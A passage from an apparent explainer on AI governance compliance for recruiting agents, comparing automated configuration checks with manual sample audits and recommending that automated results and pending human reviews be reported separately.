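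The company would also have a financial reason to stop there. Changing a retention setting takes minutes, while finding out whether recruiters understand the agent well enough to overrule it could take weeks and reveal problems. A commenter on a Microsoft blog post, who builds AI governance assessments, finds that the gap is usually not technical and that leaders lack a structured view of where they stand against frameworks such as the AI Act. This is one person's experience, and the commenter sells such assessments, but it fits the table above.

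Box-ticking is much older than compliance software, and people do it worse than software does. An auditor who works by hand can check only a sample. If 8 of a company's 400 agents keep their logs for too short a time and the auditor picks 25 agents at random, there is a 59% chance of missing all eight. An automated check of all 400 would find every one of them, as long as the inventory is complete and the check reads the right setting. It could also run every day, while a manual audit might happen once a year.

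Automation also saves staff from collecting screenshots of settings. They could spend that time talking to recruiters and rejected applicants, but it is unclear whether companies will use it this way, and some will presumably employ fewer compliance staff instead.

The reply is convincing for settings, permissions and logs, which a machine can check. It does not answer the objection about the other ten requirements, because checking one thing faster provides no evidence about another. A company can reduce the problem by reporting the two groups separately. If it reports "30 of 30 automated checks passed, 0 of 10 human reviews done" instead of a score of 75%, a board member will know to ask about the human reviews.
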